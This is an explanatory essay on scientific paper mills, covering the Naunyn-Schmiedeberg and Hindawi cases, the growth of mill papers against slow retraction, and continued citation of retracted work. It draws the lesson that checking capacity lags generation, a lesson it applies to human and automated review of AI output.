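# When generation outpaces checking: what scientific paper mills teach about overseeing AI

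## What are paper mills, and which checks were meant to stop them?

A paper mill is a business that produces fabricated or very low-quality research papers in bulk and sells them, or authorship on them, to researchers. The name dates from the 1970s, when it meant companies that sold essays and theses to students. Most of today's customers need publications for a degree or a job, and a published paper meets that need even if nobody did the research. Journals, reviewers and databases should keep such papers out, but they have often failed. The publisher Hindawi alone retracted over 8,000 paper-mill articles in 2023, according to Chemistry World.

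People who oversee artificial intelligence have a related worry, because AI models produce text, code and research faster than anyone can read it, and someone has to judge whether it is sound. Editors in scientific publishing have already faced large amounts of plausible but worthless work, and they have documented much of what happened.

### One journal's experience

In 2020 *Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* received a manuscript about a treatment that improved memory in mice with an Alzheimer's-like condition. The editor-in-chief, Roland Seifert, suspected fraud and removed it from the journal's files. Shortly afterwards somebody submitted it to a second journal, *Fundamental & Clinical Pharmacology*, with seven new authors in place of the original six. In the title, "aldosterone receptor" had been changed to "mineralocorticoid receptor", another name for the same molecule.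 The second journal published the paper online in June 2020 as *Mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist-mediated cognitive improvement in a mouse model of Alzheimer's type*, by Chen, Shi and colleagues (2020). Seifert wrote to that journal's editor and was told that peer review had gone normally and nobody needed to act. The journal has since retracted the paper.

No outsider saw the sale, but Seifert (2021), in *How Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology deals with fraudulent papers from paper mills*, infers that a mill sold the manuscript a second time without telling the new buyers that a journal had already flagged it. A later search supports the inference. Wittau, Celik and colleagues (2023), in *Fake paper identification in the pool of withdrawn and rejected manuscripts*, searched elsewhere for 2,056 manuscripts that the journal had received between 2015 and 2021 but never published.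 They found 952 resubmissions, which is unremarkable, since authors usually try another journal after a rejection. But ten papers had been published with largely different authors, and four of these had none of the original authors. One of the four included a statement that the listed authors, and no paper mill, had generated all the data. Wittau and colleagues allow that ordinary misconduct could explain the cases where some names stayed the same, but they could hardly imagine an explanation that did not involve a mill when every name had changed.

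Seifert's journal had also published fake papers. Wittau and Seifert (2023), in *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology*, count twelve, eleven of which appeared between early 2019 and early 2020. One reported that chrysophanol, a plant compound, acts against lung cancer cells. Several of its images appeared to match images in eight other articles, where they had different labels and illustrated work on diseases including leukaemia, kidney cancer and stomach cancer. The paper's authors could not supply the original data. They said a commercial laboratory had produced the figures, and agreed to the retraction.

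Science blogs had alerted Seifert to the problem in February 2020. He stopped publishing accepted papers online and paused the review of all others until their authors sent raw data. Ten accepted papers and thirty in review went no further, in nearly all cases because the authors never answered, even after as many as ten reminders. Several authors who did reply about suspect papers said they had lost their files because of the pandemic, and one said a child had spilled coffee into the computer.

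Together with ten completed or expected retractions, that made fifty papers, or about 5% of a year's submissions. A later article, *How criminal science publishing gangs damage the genesis of knowledge and technology*, adds 320 manuscripts from 2020 whose authors likewise ignored the request for data, and concludes that 30% of that year's submissions were likely fake. This estimate counts manuscripts as fake because their authors didn't reply. An author who kept poor records, or who planned to try a less demanding journal, might also fail to reply, so 30% is better read as an upper estimate.

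### What the mills sell, and to whom

Paper mills sell more than whole manuscripts. Byrne, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*, describe businesses that sell single author slots on accepted papers, datasets for clients to insert into their own manuscripts, and a full service in which mill staff submit the paper, supply invented reviewers and answer critics after publication. Mills can also cite their earlier products in later ones, which raises their customers' citation counts. Much of this is allegation or informed guesswork, as Byrne and colleagues acknowledge, because few people have studied mills from the inside. Seifert's correspondence hints at how mills divide the work. The English was decent in the papers but extremely poor in the emails about them. Supposedly unrelated author groups also wrote to him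 within minutes or hours of one another, in similar words, as if one employee were working through a stack of cases.

Advertisements are firmer evidence. Richardson (2026), with Spencer Hong and Anna Abalkina, collected 18,710 from seven businesses in seven countries. Times Higher Education's *Price of a scientific article?* reports that first authorship cost between $57 and $5,631, with a median of $788, and that the median for fifth authorship was $420. The most expensive positions generally came from a mill in Russia. Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot* reports that an Indian mill priced all its positions below $150 and also advertised patents and textbook authorship.

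A paper with five authors, each paying an amount between those two medians, would bring in roughly $2,100 to $3,900. That fits an email Seifert received, probably from a mill, which offered him $2,000 for each of his papers if it could appear under other people's names, or $1,000 if he stayed on as an author and added names the sender supplied. A mill that fabricates its manuscripts presumably spends less than that on each. The medians are based on asking prices, though, and none of the seven businesses operates from China, where eleven of the journal's twelve fakes originated.

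Mills sell customers an article and guarantee to place it in a journal, as Full Fact's *Paper Mills* notes. The guarantee matters because employers count publications. Byrne and colleagues think the likely buyers are academics, research students and clinicians who must publish but lack the time, training or facilities for research. Some hospital doctors, for example, need papers to keep their jobs or win promotion but spend their working day treating patients. Some institutions also pay cash for publications, and the reward can cover the mill's fee. Among retraction notices for cancer papers, Byrne and colleagues found 204 that mentioned a mill, an undisclosed third party or a sale, and 186 of the retracted papers came from hospitals in China. But three-quarters of the 204 notices were part of mass retractions, so the count partly reflects which journals had investigated.

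Mills keep their costs down by reusing material. Seifert concluded that they assembled figures from a library of stock images, flipping some and relabelling others. The text can follow a template too. Humans have around 40,000 genes, and a standard kind of study reduces the activity of one gene in one type of cancer cell and records what happens. A mill can change the gene and the cancer to get a paper that no one has published before. In 2017, Byrne and a colleague, Labbé, noticed that many papers of this kind were strikingly alike and made the same mistake. The papers presented a genetic sequence as a neutral control when it would have acted on a human gene. Independent laboratories would be unlikely to make the same mistake so often.

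### The checks, in order

A submission first reaches an editor, who is often a working scientist paid little or nothing for the role. The publisher pays for this stage from subscriptions or author fees. The editor considers whether the paper suits the journal and looks competent, and software compares its wording with published text. All the fakes at Seifert's journal passed the software check. Publishers have since added tools that look for signs of mill work. A shared system, the STM Integrity Hub, screens about 125,000 papers a month and flags an estimated 1,000 as suspect, according to Times Higher Education's *'Unseen' efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit*. People still make the final decision. Editors have traditionally assumed that the authors exist and did the work they describe. Seifert's journal did not require a university email address until June 2020.

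The next check is peer review, in which other researchers assess a submitted paper before a journal decides whether to publish it. Journals rarely pay these reviewers, so they work in their free time or in hours paid for by the universities and hospitals that employ them. Reviewers judge whether the methods suit the question and whether the conclusions follow from the data, but they have mostly trusted that the data exist.

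With few exceptions, the review of mill papers at Seifert's journal was uneventful. Wittau and Seifert compared the twelve fakes with 733 other papers and found that the average time from submission to publication was almost the same, 126 days for the fakes and 130 for the others. Twelve papers from one journal are a small sample, and the comparison group may contain undetected fakes. Still, the editors seem to have noticed nothing odd about the handling of these papers. In some cases the reviewers were fake too. The journal let authors suggest reviewers, and some of these returned short, empty reports within minutes. Editors used suggested reviewers only as a last resort, after as many as ten failed attempts to recruit someone they trusted. Honest reviewers were exhausted, partly by the volume of submissions, which the mills had helped to increase.

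Many employers credit only papers in indexed journals, meaning journals listed in a database such as Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, or Web of Science, owned by the data company Clarivate. Universities pay for access to these databases. The databases select journals but leave the journals to judge individual papers, so they rely on the good faith of editors as well as authors. They can also remove a journal, which is called deindexing, and many employers then stop counting its papers. Popular Science's *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature* explains that indexes may do this to journals that publish too many compromised papers. Honest authors in those journals then lose out along with the mill's customers.

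Readers can also raise concerns about published papers on PubPeer, a website where they often post under pseudonyms. A small non-profit runs the site, and the commenters are unpaid. They take much less on trust than editors or reviewers do, but they cannot compel anyone to respond. In July 2019, *Oxidative Medicine and Cellular Longevity* published a paper on a traditional Chinese prescription for Alzheimer's disease. Two pseudonymous PubPeer users pointed out that part of one figure resembled an image in another article. The journal retracted the paper nearly six years after publishing it and credited the two users in its notice, *RETRACTION* (2025). The paper may not have come from a mill, since readers report doubtful figures in ordinary papers the same way.

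The last check is retraction, a journal's public withdrawal of a published paper as unreliable. Editors and publishers carry it out, sometimes with help from the authors' institution, and the publisher pays for the staff time. Byrne and colleagues point out that a retraction brings a publisher no income and few citations, which gives it little reason to hurry. Retraction also depends on authors answering letters and handing over evidence. Some authors Seifert contacted agreed to retract within hours, several almost simultaneously and without admitting fraud, while others took up to six months to reply.

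The journal retracted its fake papers an average of 668 days after publishing them, and one after six years. Other papers cited each of them about four times before the retraction and about four times after it. Wittau and colleagues wrote to the journals that had published the ten papers with exchanged authors, and two replied. More than four months later, none of the ten had been retracted or carried a warning.

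### Generation cost and verification cost

The resources needed to produce a plausible piece of work, and those needed to find out whether it is sound, help explain why these checks failed. Byrne and colleagues note that a genuine study of a human gene requires funding, ethical approval, materials, and experiments that researchers must refine and repeat, all before anyone starts writing. A mill can skip most of these steps.

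When nearly everyone had to do research to produce a paper, the effort worked as a filter. Few people could produce a competent-looking paper on cancer cells without a laboratory and some training, and someone who had both could usually do the real experiment. Editors and reviewers could therefore rely on proxies, which are easily seen features, such as fluent prose or a citation count, that stand in for the quality a checker cares about. Paper mills learned to supply the proxies without the research. Producing a paper became much easier, but a reviewer who wanted to be certain of its results still had to obtain and check the original files or repeat the experiment.

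Seifert's demand for raw data is easy for an honest author to meet, since the files already exist and can be sent in an afternoon, but a mill has to invent them. He calls it the most effective measure against mills, and the forty papers that fell away in 2020 support him. The journal's troubles continued, however. *An extra pair of eyes* (van Diest, Seifert and van der Heyden, 2025) examines 26 retractions that the journal issued in 2023 and 2024. Half concerned papers published in 2022 or later, after the rule had come in. In at least fourteen cases, the authors provided raw data when the journal challenged them, but the files did not settle the doubts. Some of these papers may not have come from mills. The journal now also screens its articles after publication, and has found some that describe mice weighing about 400 grams, more than ten times the usual weight.

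AI oversight means people or other systems checking an AI's output and behaviour, during training and in use. In training, a person or an automated grader (an AI model or program that scores another AI's output) rates a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to adjust the model. In use, a programmer reviews the code a model has written, or a scientist reads its analysis. A model can produce a long report with orderly prose, figures and references in minutes, so those features are weak evidence that the analysis is right. The reader has to check the substance or hand the job to a grader that may be relying on the same features.

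## How fast has fraud grown, and how slowly has it been corrected?

Seifert's journal is one of tens of thousands, so its troubles cannot show how quickly paper mills have grown elsewhere. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to measure that growth. The team merged experts' lists of suspected mill products, which gave them 32,786 different papers. Experts usually find such papers by searching, by hand or with software, for text and images repeated across articles that have no reason to share them. The team counted the papers by year of publication, then counted papers that journals later retracted, papers that drew comments on PubPeer, and all scientific articles.

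All of these had grown roughly exponentially, so each has a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* years, which gives the six-year figures below.

| Papers | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 16-fold |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 3.5-fold |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 3.2-fold |
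| All scientific articles | 15 years | 1.3-fold |

At these rates, the number of suspected mill papers for every retracted paper rises about 4.5-fold in six years (16 divided by 3.5). Retractions grew much faster than science as a whole, but still more slowly than suspected mill papers. The same arithmetic applies to any checker whose capacity grows more slowly than its workload, including a team that reviews AI output. More accurate reviews would not close the gap unless the team could also do more of them.

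These growth rates can't continue for long. The share of all articles that are suspected mill papers rises twelvefold in six years, so a share of 1% would pass 100% after about eleven years. The trend lines are based on papers published up to about 2020, and the later values are projections. Publishers say they have improved since then. Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025) reports that PLOS, a non-profit publisher, now screens new papers, authors and editors more thoroughly. IEEE, an engineering society that publishes conference papers, believes it identifies almost all substandard submissions, but neither statement came with numbers.

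The known total is also small. The 32,786 papers span many years, while researchers published about 5.6 million articles in 2020 alone. Richardson and colleagues think the true number of mill papers is far higher, because experts agree that most have gone undetected.

### More fraud, or more people looking?

The main objection to the growth figures is that they count only the fakes that have been found. Far more people search for mill papers now than fifteen years ago, and they have better software, so they could have found more each year even if the mills' output had stayed the same. Retraction figures are open to a similar doubt. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) notes that some people take a rising retraction rate as a sign that science is getting better at correcting itself. Richardson and colleagues concede that changes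 in detection effort could produce a false trend, and that fraud may always have been common.

Part of their answer comes from errata, the notices in which journals correct a mistake but let the paper stand. They compared six neighbouring areas of RNA biology between 2002 and 2022. In every area, journals issued errata for 1.5% to 2.5% of papers, which suggests that people were rereading the literature at similar rates. Retraction rates varied much more. Journals retracted about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9, while the rate for papers on microRNAs and cancer peaked at around 4%. MicroRNAs are short RNA molecules that regulate genes, and experts suspect that mills are especially drawn to them. If the gap came only from closer reading of microRNA papers, those papers should have had more errata too.

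This is some evidence that the differences between fields are real, but it is weaker evidence about growth over time. Errata are also an imperfect measure of scrutiny. Authors often request them after noticing their own mistakes, whereas the people who hunt for mill papers are mostly outsiders looking for signs of fraud. A few volunteers focusing on microRNA papers could raise the retraction rate without changing the number of errata.

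A better test would apply one fixed method to papers from every year, so that changes in the number of volunteers couldn't affect the result. A classifier for cancer papers comes close by looking for text similar to that of retracted mill papers. Lagidze (2026), in *In the early 2000s about one in a hundred published cancer research*, reports that the share of papers with such similarities rose from about 1 in 100 in the early 2000s to nearly 1 in 6 by 2022. The method has its own bias, though, because software trained on recent fakes may miss older ones written to a different template.

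The dates in the mill corpus are further, if slight, evidence that fraud has really grown. Richardson and colleagues sorted papers by date of publication rather than detection, so a new search tool should add fakes to earlier years as well as recent ones. That holds only if people run the tool on old papers, and investigators may well prefer recent work. Taken together, the evidence makes real growth likely. The 1.5-year doubling time is less certain, and is best read as the growth rate of detected mill papers.

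The objection has little bearing on how well journals correct the record, because that question is about papers someone has already identified. If fraud was always widespread, the backlog of uncorrected papers is older and larger than it appears from the corpus.

### Known problems that stay in print

To see how mills work in batches, Richardson and colleagues collected PubPeer reports of images that appeared in more than one article, and linked any two articles that shared an image. They kept only clusters of at least 30 articles and checked a random sample of the links in each. This left 2,213 articles joined by 4,188 links in 20 separate clusters, the largest with 622 articles.

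Within these clusters, the team looked for tighter groups of articles. Nearly every group was concentrated in a short period and among a few publishers, as would be expected if a mill used its stock images to produce a batch of papers and placed them in cooperative journals. If researchers had copied the images independently, the articles would have been more scattered.

Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213 articles by March 2024, when the team collected its retraction data. More than 90% of the articles had appeared by the end of 2020, so recent publication cannot explain the low rate. Some of the articles may be innocent, because a genuine study would also show up in the network if a mill stole an image from it. But such theft would have to be very common to account for the nearly 1,460 unretracted articles.

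The wider corpus looks similar. Journals had retracted 8,589 (28.7%) of the 29,956 suspected mill papers that the team could find in OpenAlex, an open index of research. Richardson and colleagues project that only around 25% will ever be retracted. That is below the current rate, presumably because they expect new mill papers to appear faster than journals can retract them.

Other groups of flawed papers have been corrected less often. Live Science's *Fake studies are slowing lifesaving medical research* reports that 97% of 712 problematic genetics papers identified by Byrne and her colleagues remained uncorrected. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* describes a more recent audit that looked for papers citing nonexistent sources, and reports that publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the cases at the time. Neither set consists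 only of mill products. A wrong genetic sequence or an invented reference can come from carelessness, but it still needs correcting.

Deindexing a journal could in principle deal with many papers at once. Web of Science and Scopus each remove roughly a hundred journals a year, but about ten times as many publish suspected mill papers. Most of those journals may not deserve removal, since a journal with two fakes among a thousand articles differs from one that a mill controls. Still, Richardson and colleagues estimate that only about 10% of suspected mill papers will ever sit in a deindexed journal. Sellers also adapt, and one broker replaced deindexed journals on its list with new ones.

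Publishers can act quickly when they choose to investigate a whole set of papers. Most retractions in 2023, the year of Hindawi's mass retractions, came in batches of more than ten. Once an investigator has established that a group of papers shares images, reviewers or authors, the publisher doesn't have to investigate each one from scratch. But someone has to find the connection first, and Richardson and colleagues write that isolated individuals have done most of this work and that some of them have faced legal threats.

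### How long a retraction takes

Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024), in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, found a median delay of 22 months between publication and retraction for 887 papers on microRNAs. A quarter took longer than 39 months. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*, found a median of about 26 months for 582 papers on tumours of the brain and nervous system. A quarter of those took more than four and a half years, and the slowest took 27 years. Retraction notices or investigators had linked only about a third of the papers in each study to mills, so these delays describe retractions in general, not just those of mill papers.

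If paper mill output doubles every 18 months, mills will be publishing about 2.3 times as many papers a year at the end of a 22-month investigation as at the start.

Readers usually get no formal warning before a paper is retracted. A journal can publish an "expression of concern", a notice that it has doubts about a paper and is looking into them. But Zhu and colleagues found that journals had issued an expression of concern or a correction for only 40 of the 887 papers before retracting them. Journals typically retracted those 40 about nine months later.

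These medians understate the problem because they leave out every flawed paper that no journal has retracted. They can also make recent performance look better than it is, because slow retractions of recent papers haven't happened yet. Gao and colleagues found shorter delays for newer papers, but this doesn't necessarily mean that journals have become quicker. They collected their data at the end of 2025, so a paper from 2022 could not have had a delay of more than four years, while a paper from 2005 could have had one of twenty.

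### Citations after retraction

Many researchers never see retraction notices, or ignore them. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature journal retracts error-ridden cancer biology paper cited nearly 200 times* described a liver cancer study that mainly used the cell line SMMC-7721. Specialists had known for years that this line was unreliable, and Byrne, who knows the field's faulty cell lines well, spotted it at once. The account doesn't link the paper to a mill, but the paper collected nearly 200 citations while a flaw that specialists could recognize went uncorrected.

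Papers often continue to collect citations after retraction. Zhu and colleagues found that 621 of 792 retracted microRNA papers with any citations had gained at least one after retraction. About 30% had more citations after retraction than before. Gao and colleagues report 35% for brain and nervous-system tumours. These before-and-after comparisons need care because the two periods can differ in length. A paper retracted after one year and then followed for five has had much longer to collect citations after retraction than before.

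Publication delays explain some of the citations, since an author may have finished writing before the retraction notice appeared, but they can't explain most of the late ones. In a sample of 87 retracted papers, Zhu and colleagues counted 478 later citations, of which 208 came more than a year after retraction. Only 19 of the 478 citing articles mentioned the retraction. Most cited the retracted paper as background or when discussing their own results, but 14 used it in their methods, for example to build a model, and one used its data in a new analysis.

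Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, checked this on a larger scale. They collected the sentences in which other articles cited any of 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. To allow for publication delays, they counted a citation as late only if it came after the calendar year of the retraction. Of the 13,252 sentences with late citations, 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

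The exceptions are famous cases. Hsiao and Schneider cite an earlier study of Andrew Wakefield's paper in *The Lancet* linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The journal fully retracted the paper in 2010, after years of news coverage, and the study found that about 72% of citations from 2011 to 2018 acknowledged the retraction. Authors evidently can take account of a retraction when they know about it, but the obscure single-gene cancer papers that mills favour get no such publicity.

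Researchers disagree about how much a retraction reduces citations. The 2016 study found that retracted papers received significantly fewer citations afterwards than papers published in the same journals on the same dates. Zhu and colleagues conclude that retraction made no difference to citations of microRNA papers, since the retracted papers and a comparison group had similar totals. But in their data, the odds of gaining more citations after the retraction date than before it were about 0.6 times as high for the retracted papers as for the comparison papers. Retraction probably does discourage citation, but many authors go on citing retracted papers as if they had not been retracted.

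Some of those authors may be working with a mill. Zhu and colleagues found that journals later retracted 12 of 414 articles that had cited the retracted papers, or 2.9%, compared with 0.5% of a control group. This difference fits the allegation that mills cite their own products, but it could also arise if careless authors make other mistakes that lead to retraction.

### From papers to guidelines and patents

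Doctors seldom base a decision on one laboratory paper and are more likely to rely on a clinical guideline. Guidelines draw on systematic reviews, which combine the results of all the studies of a question, so a bad paper can affect practice even if no doctor has read it. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025) records 124 citations of mill papers in such reviews after the papers were retracted, 13 of them more than 500 days after. A study in *The BMJ* found that retracted studies had also reached 157 clinical guidelines through systematic reviews, according to AusDoc's *Retracted studies ‘contaminate’ 157 clinical practice guidelines, BMJ study finds*. Those retracted studies did not necessarily come from mills.

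Starting in 2019, research papers listed the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network as an author affiliation, though it did not exist as a scientific body. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) calls it an authorship-for-sale scheme and reports on an analysis, posted in August 2026, of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author who listed that affiliation. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited these papers.

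According to earlier work in *Beyond Retractions* (2026), the network's members cited one another's papers and thanked a fake funder, which may help explain how it gained credibility. A reader who checked for an institution, a funder and a record of citations would have found all three. Digital Science's *Taxpayers money awarded to researchers associated with fictitious network* (2025) counted just over 120 publications by 331 authors between 2019 and 2022. That is so far below 2,000 that the two analyses almost certainly counted different things, so it is safer to treat the larger number as a description of one dataset than as the size of the scheme.

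Guidelines can also cite a paper without relying on it for their recommendations. They cite many sources as background, and some Pharmakon papers may contain real research by people who bought or gave away a place on the author list. To learn whether any patient's treatment changed, someone would have to remove the suspect papers from each guideline and see whether its advice still stood. This is much more work than checking the papers before citing them. The same problem arises when people build on AI output before anyone has reviewed it, because correcting the original leaves everything derived from it still to be checked.

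### Mills that sell citations

The statistician Adrian Barnett and his colleagues examined whether mills had distorted citation counts in molecular oncology, the study of cancer at the level of genes and proteins. According to the Chinese news report *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍* (许, 2026), they ran a text classifier on 33,159 papers published between 2012 and 2023 in 20 prominent journals. The classifier flagged 4,085 papers (12.3%), including at least one from every journal except *Nature Cancer*.

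Flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as the others. The gap was widest in the first few years, which matter most for a journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other work cites its recent articles. Flagged papers also tended to cite each other. They accounted for 57% of the citations at two journals, *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*. At the second journal, the team estimated that flagged papers had raised the two-year citation rate by 10% to 21% each year. Barnett thinks customers buy high citation counts along with the paper.

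Adam Day, who founded the research-integrity company Clear Skies, objected that earlier work had found the classifier flagging genuine papers. Barnett replied that some of the 4,085 might be genuine, but that the sample was large enough for the overall pattern to hold. But a large sample reduces random error, not systematic error, which is the worry here. The classifier might tend to flag papers in a fashionable area, such as non-coding RNA in cancer, where honest researchers would also cite each other heavily and their papers would also gather citations quickly.

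Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that the flagged papers had fewer readers than the others and that people opened them less often online. This is harder to explain by the field being fashionable, because honest papers in such a field should attract more readers as well as more citations. If a mill had supplied the citations, one would expect the papers to have many citations but few readers.

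An employer who prefers candidates with well-cited papers in high-impact journals may therefore be rewarding the mills' customers, and a publisher that retracted the papers could lower its own journal's impact factor. BioMed Central, the Springer Nature company that publishes both journals, has said it is reviewing the findings and will act where appropriate. While the review was under way, it declined to comment on whether suspect papers had inflated its journals' impact factors.

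## How did fabricated papers get past editors and reviewers?

A fake paper can pass peer review because honest reviewers miss it, or because a mill has bribed the editor, invented the reviewers or taken over the journal. More time and better training might help honest reviewers spot fakes, but they wouldn't stop mills from corrupting the review process.

Sometimes a paper's contents show which is more likely. To catch the chrysophanol paper at Seifert's journal, a reviewer would have had to compare its images with those in eight other articles, so a careful reader could easily have missed the problem. It is much harder to believe that anyone carefully read a breast cancer paper published by Hindawi that contains the words "the placement of the bosom tumor is curable". Software had probably swapped "breast" for a synonym to hide copied text. James Heathers, a critic of Hindawi who blogs as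 jamesclaims, found the paper by searching the publisher's archive for "bosom" about two years after the scandal there broke, and he quotes the sentence in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*.

### Hindawi's special issues

Hindawi started in Cairo in 1997 and grew to more than 200 journals. They were open access, so anyone could read the articles for free, and authors or their institutions paid a fee for each article published. The American publisher Wiley bought the company in January 2021 for $298 million. In its press release, *Wiley acquires Hindawi* (2021), Wiley projected Hindawi's 2020 revenue at about $40 million, with growth of 50% a year.

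Hindawi was notorious in the mid-2010s for persistent emails inviting academics to submit papers, according to *Trouble at paper mill*, published by the British think tank HEPI. But it generally retracted papers that readers reported as fraudulent, according to the introduction to *Hindawi Garbage Sorting System, Based on Citations*, a 2023 guest post by the pseudonymous PubPeer user Parashorea tomentella.

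Much of Hindawi's growth came from special issues, collections of articles on one topic. Outside researchers, called guest editors, handle the submissions and find the reviewers. In return, according to Hindawi's *Special Issues* page, each team of guest editors could publish up to three of its own papers in the issue for free. Special issues let a journal expand quickly without hiring many staff, but they give outsiders control over what it accepts.

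*What is going on in Hindawi special issues?* (Wise, 2022) reports that the journal *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing* published 269 papers in 2019, 368 in 2020 and 1,212 in 2021. By October 2022, the journal had published 2,429 that year, nine times its 2019 total. Nick Wise, a Cambridge researcher who investigates scientific fraud in his spare time, thought such growth would have been nearly impossible without guest editors.

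Wise examined a special issue on energy emissions from digital devices. *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (Times Higher Education, 2022) reports that some of its 62 papers were about table tennis or childhood literacy. Together, the papers cited one academic in Jordan 139 times. Only four of the corresponding authors gave an email address that matched their stated institution. Another 51 used addresses at a single university where none of them worked, and many of these were nearly sequential, as if somebody had bought them in a block.

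The psychologist Dorothy Bishop examined the dates printed on the papers. In one 2022 special issue of the same journal, authors submitted their revisions an average of about 20 days after the originals. In that time, an editor had to recruit at least two reviewers and wait for their reports, and the authors had to respond. Heathers calls this impossible and thinks even 60 days would have been very fast. Speed is weak evidence on its own, since some journals encourage quick decisions, but a whole issue handled this quickly is hard to explain innocently.

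### How the mills took over the reviewing

Hindawi's own investigators found reviews with duplicated text, reviewers who returned reports extremely quickly, and a few people who wrote a very large number of reviews. Somebody had also misused the databases that publishers use to vet reviewers. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) reports that the company suspected "coordinated peer review rings", in which editors and reviewers worked together to get papers published.

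Sometimes the editor was not the person named on the issue. Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems* (2023) describes a professor who used a former student's email account for all the correspondence on special issues of two Hindawi journals. The issues contained nearly 300 articles, which Bishop described as "mostly meaningless gobbledegook". In another case, the guest editor seemed to be a real academic, but the contact address had previously appeared on the website of a Chinese paper mill, Olive Academic. For Better Science's *Welcome agent cooperate with us* (2024) concludes that the company had organised the entire issue. The shared address is circumstantial evidence, and only Hindawi's records could show whether anyone had reviewed the papers.

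In July 2024 slides for Wiley, Flintoft (2024) described the company's old approach as based on "trust and tradition", with minimal identity checks for authors, reviewers and editors. A mill that could invent an email address could therefore supply the author, the reviewer and sometimes the editor.

### Warnings, retractions and costs

Publishers had reason to expect this kind of fraud. Heathers lists public warnings, including a December 2019 article on how special-issue scams work and why a mill would run one. A year later, the *Journal of Nanoparticle Research* described how people posing as well-known researchers had set up a fake special issue in the journal. In July 2021, Retraction Watch reported that Elsevier might retract about 400 papers because of similar scams.

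Readers had also left more than 2,000 PubPeer comments on Hindawi's own papers before August 2022. Not all of these were necessarily about mills, but some pointed out nonsensical mathematics or irrelevant citations, which are common signs of mill work. Hindawi didn't routinely monitor the site, and its policy was to investigate such concerns only when somebody raised them with the company directly.

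Heathers says Wiley noticed the problem in August 2022, 20 months after it bought Hindawi. By Hindawi's account, its investigation began that April, when the chief editor of one journal raised concerns about papers in a special issue. Staff checked the rest of the journal and found suspicious reviewers who had worked on many of its papers. They then found the same people at the company's other journals. Wiley's lawyers and data specialists joined the investigation in August.

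In September 2022, Hindawi announced that it would retract 511 papers from 16 journals. Wiley announced about 1,200 more the following April, all from special issues and many linked to the same people, according to the *Wiley statement* (2023). Hindawi retracted at least 8,000 papers in 2023, more than Retraction Watch had recorded in any previous year from all publishers combined. NAICU's *Flood of Fake Science Forces Multiple Journal Closures* (2024) puts the total over two years at more than 11,300.

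Hindawi's investigators recommended the first 511 retractions based on reviewer activity alone, without judging the science in each paper. Contreras-Muñoz, Zahn-Muñoz and colleagues (2025) found in *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* that compromised peer review was a reason for 247 of the 254 nursing-related retractions in the 2023 wave. So the 11,300 retractions are not a count of fabricated papers, since some authors may have done real research and submitted it to an issue run by a corrupt editor. Their papers would have needed a fresh review before anyone could rely on them.

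Wiley closed four heavily compromised journals in May 2023 and another 19 a year later, describing the later closures as normal business practice. *Wiley close 19 journals from Hindawi takeover* (King, 2024) reports that Web of Science had already removed 11 of the 19. Wiley said the other eight either attracted too few articles or overlapped with stronger journals it owned. Anna Abalkina, who studies academic corruption, noted that several of the 19 had huge numbers of retractions, which suggested to her that mills had attacked them on a large scale. Both explanations may be true, since a journal that loses its indexing or reputation will struggle to attract honest authors.

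Wiley stopped publishing Hindawi special issues from mid-October 2022 to mid-January 2023. The pause cost the company $9 million in revenue in one quarter, and its share price fell 16% on the day it announced the results. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023) reports that Wiley estimated the lost revenue for the following financial year at $35 million to $40 million, about as much as Hindawi had been expected to earn in the whole year before the purchase. Wiley also decided to drop the Hindawi name.

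### A few editors at PLOS ONE

Hindawi might have been unusually careless, so a journal with a better reputation is a useful comparison. *PLOS ONE*, a large journal, names the editor who handled each paper. Richardson and colleagues used these names to test whether some editors had accepted far more bad papers than chance could explain. Their data covered 18,329 editors and 276,956 articles published since 2006, of which the journal had retracted 702.

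Retraction rates vary from year to year, so the team could not simply compare editors' total retractions. Suppose an editor accepted *n*<sub>*y*</sub> papers in year *y*, and the journal later retracted a fraction *p*<sub>*y*</sub> of all its papers from that year. If the editor's papers were retracted at the journal's average rate each year, the expected number of retractions would be the sum of *n*<sub>*y*</sub> × *p*<sub>*y*</sub> over all years. A Poisson binomial test gives the probability, at those rates, of at least as many retractions as the editor had.

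For example, the journal's overall retraction rate is about 0.25%. At that rate, an editor who accepted 100 papers would have 0.25 retractions on average, and about a six-in-a-million chance of five or more. Even among 18,329 such editors, anyone would be unlikely to reach five by luck. Because the team tested so many people, it also applied a correction designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged editors to 5%.

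The test flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for papers that drew PubPeer comments, with some editors on both lists. The team added others whose own submissions had gone unusually often to flagged colleagues, which brought the total to 45, or 0.25% of all editors. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones, and 25 of them had also written papers that the journal retracted.

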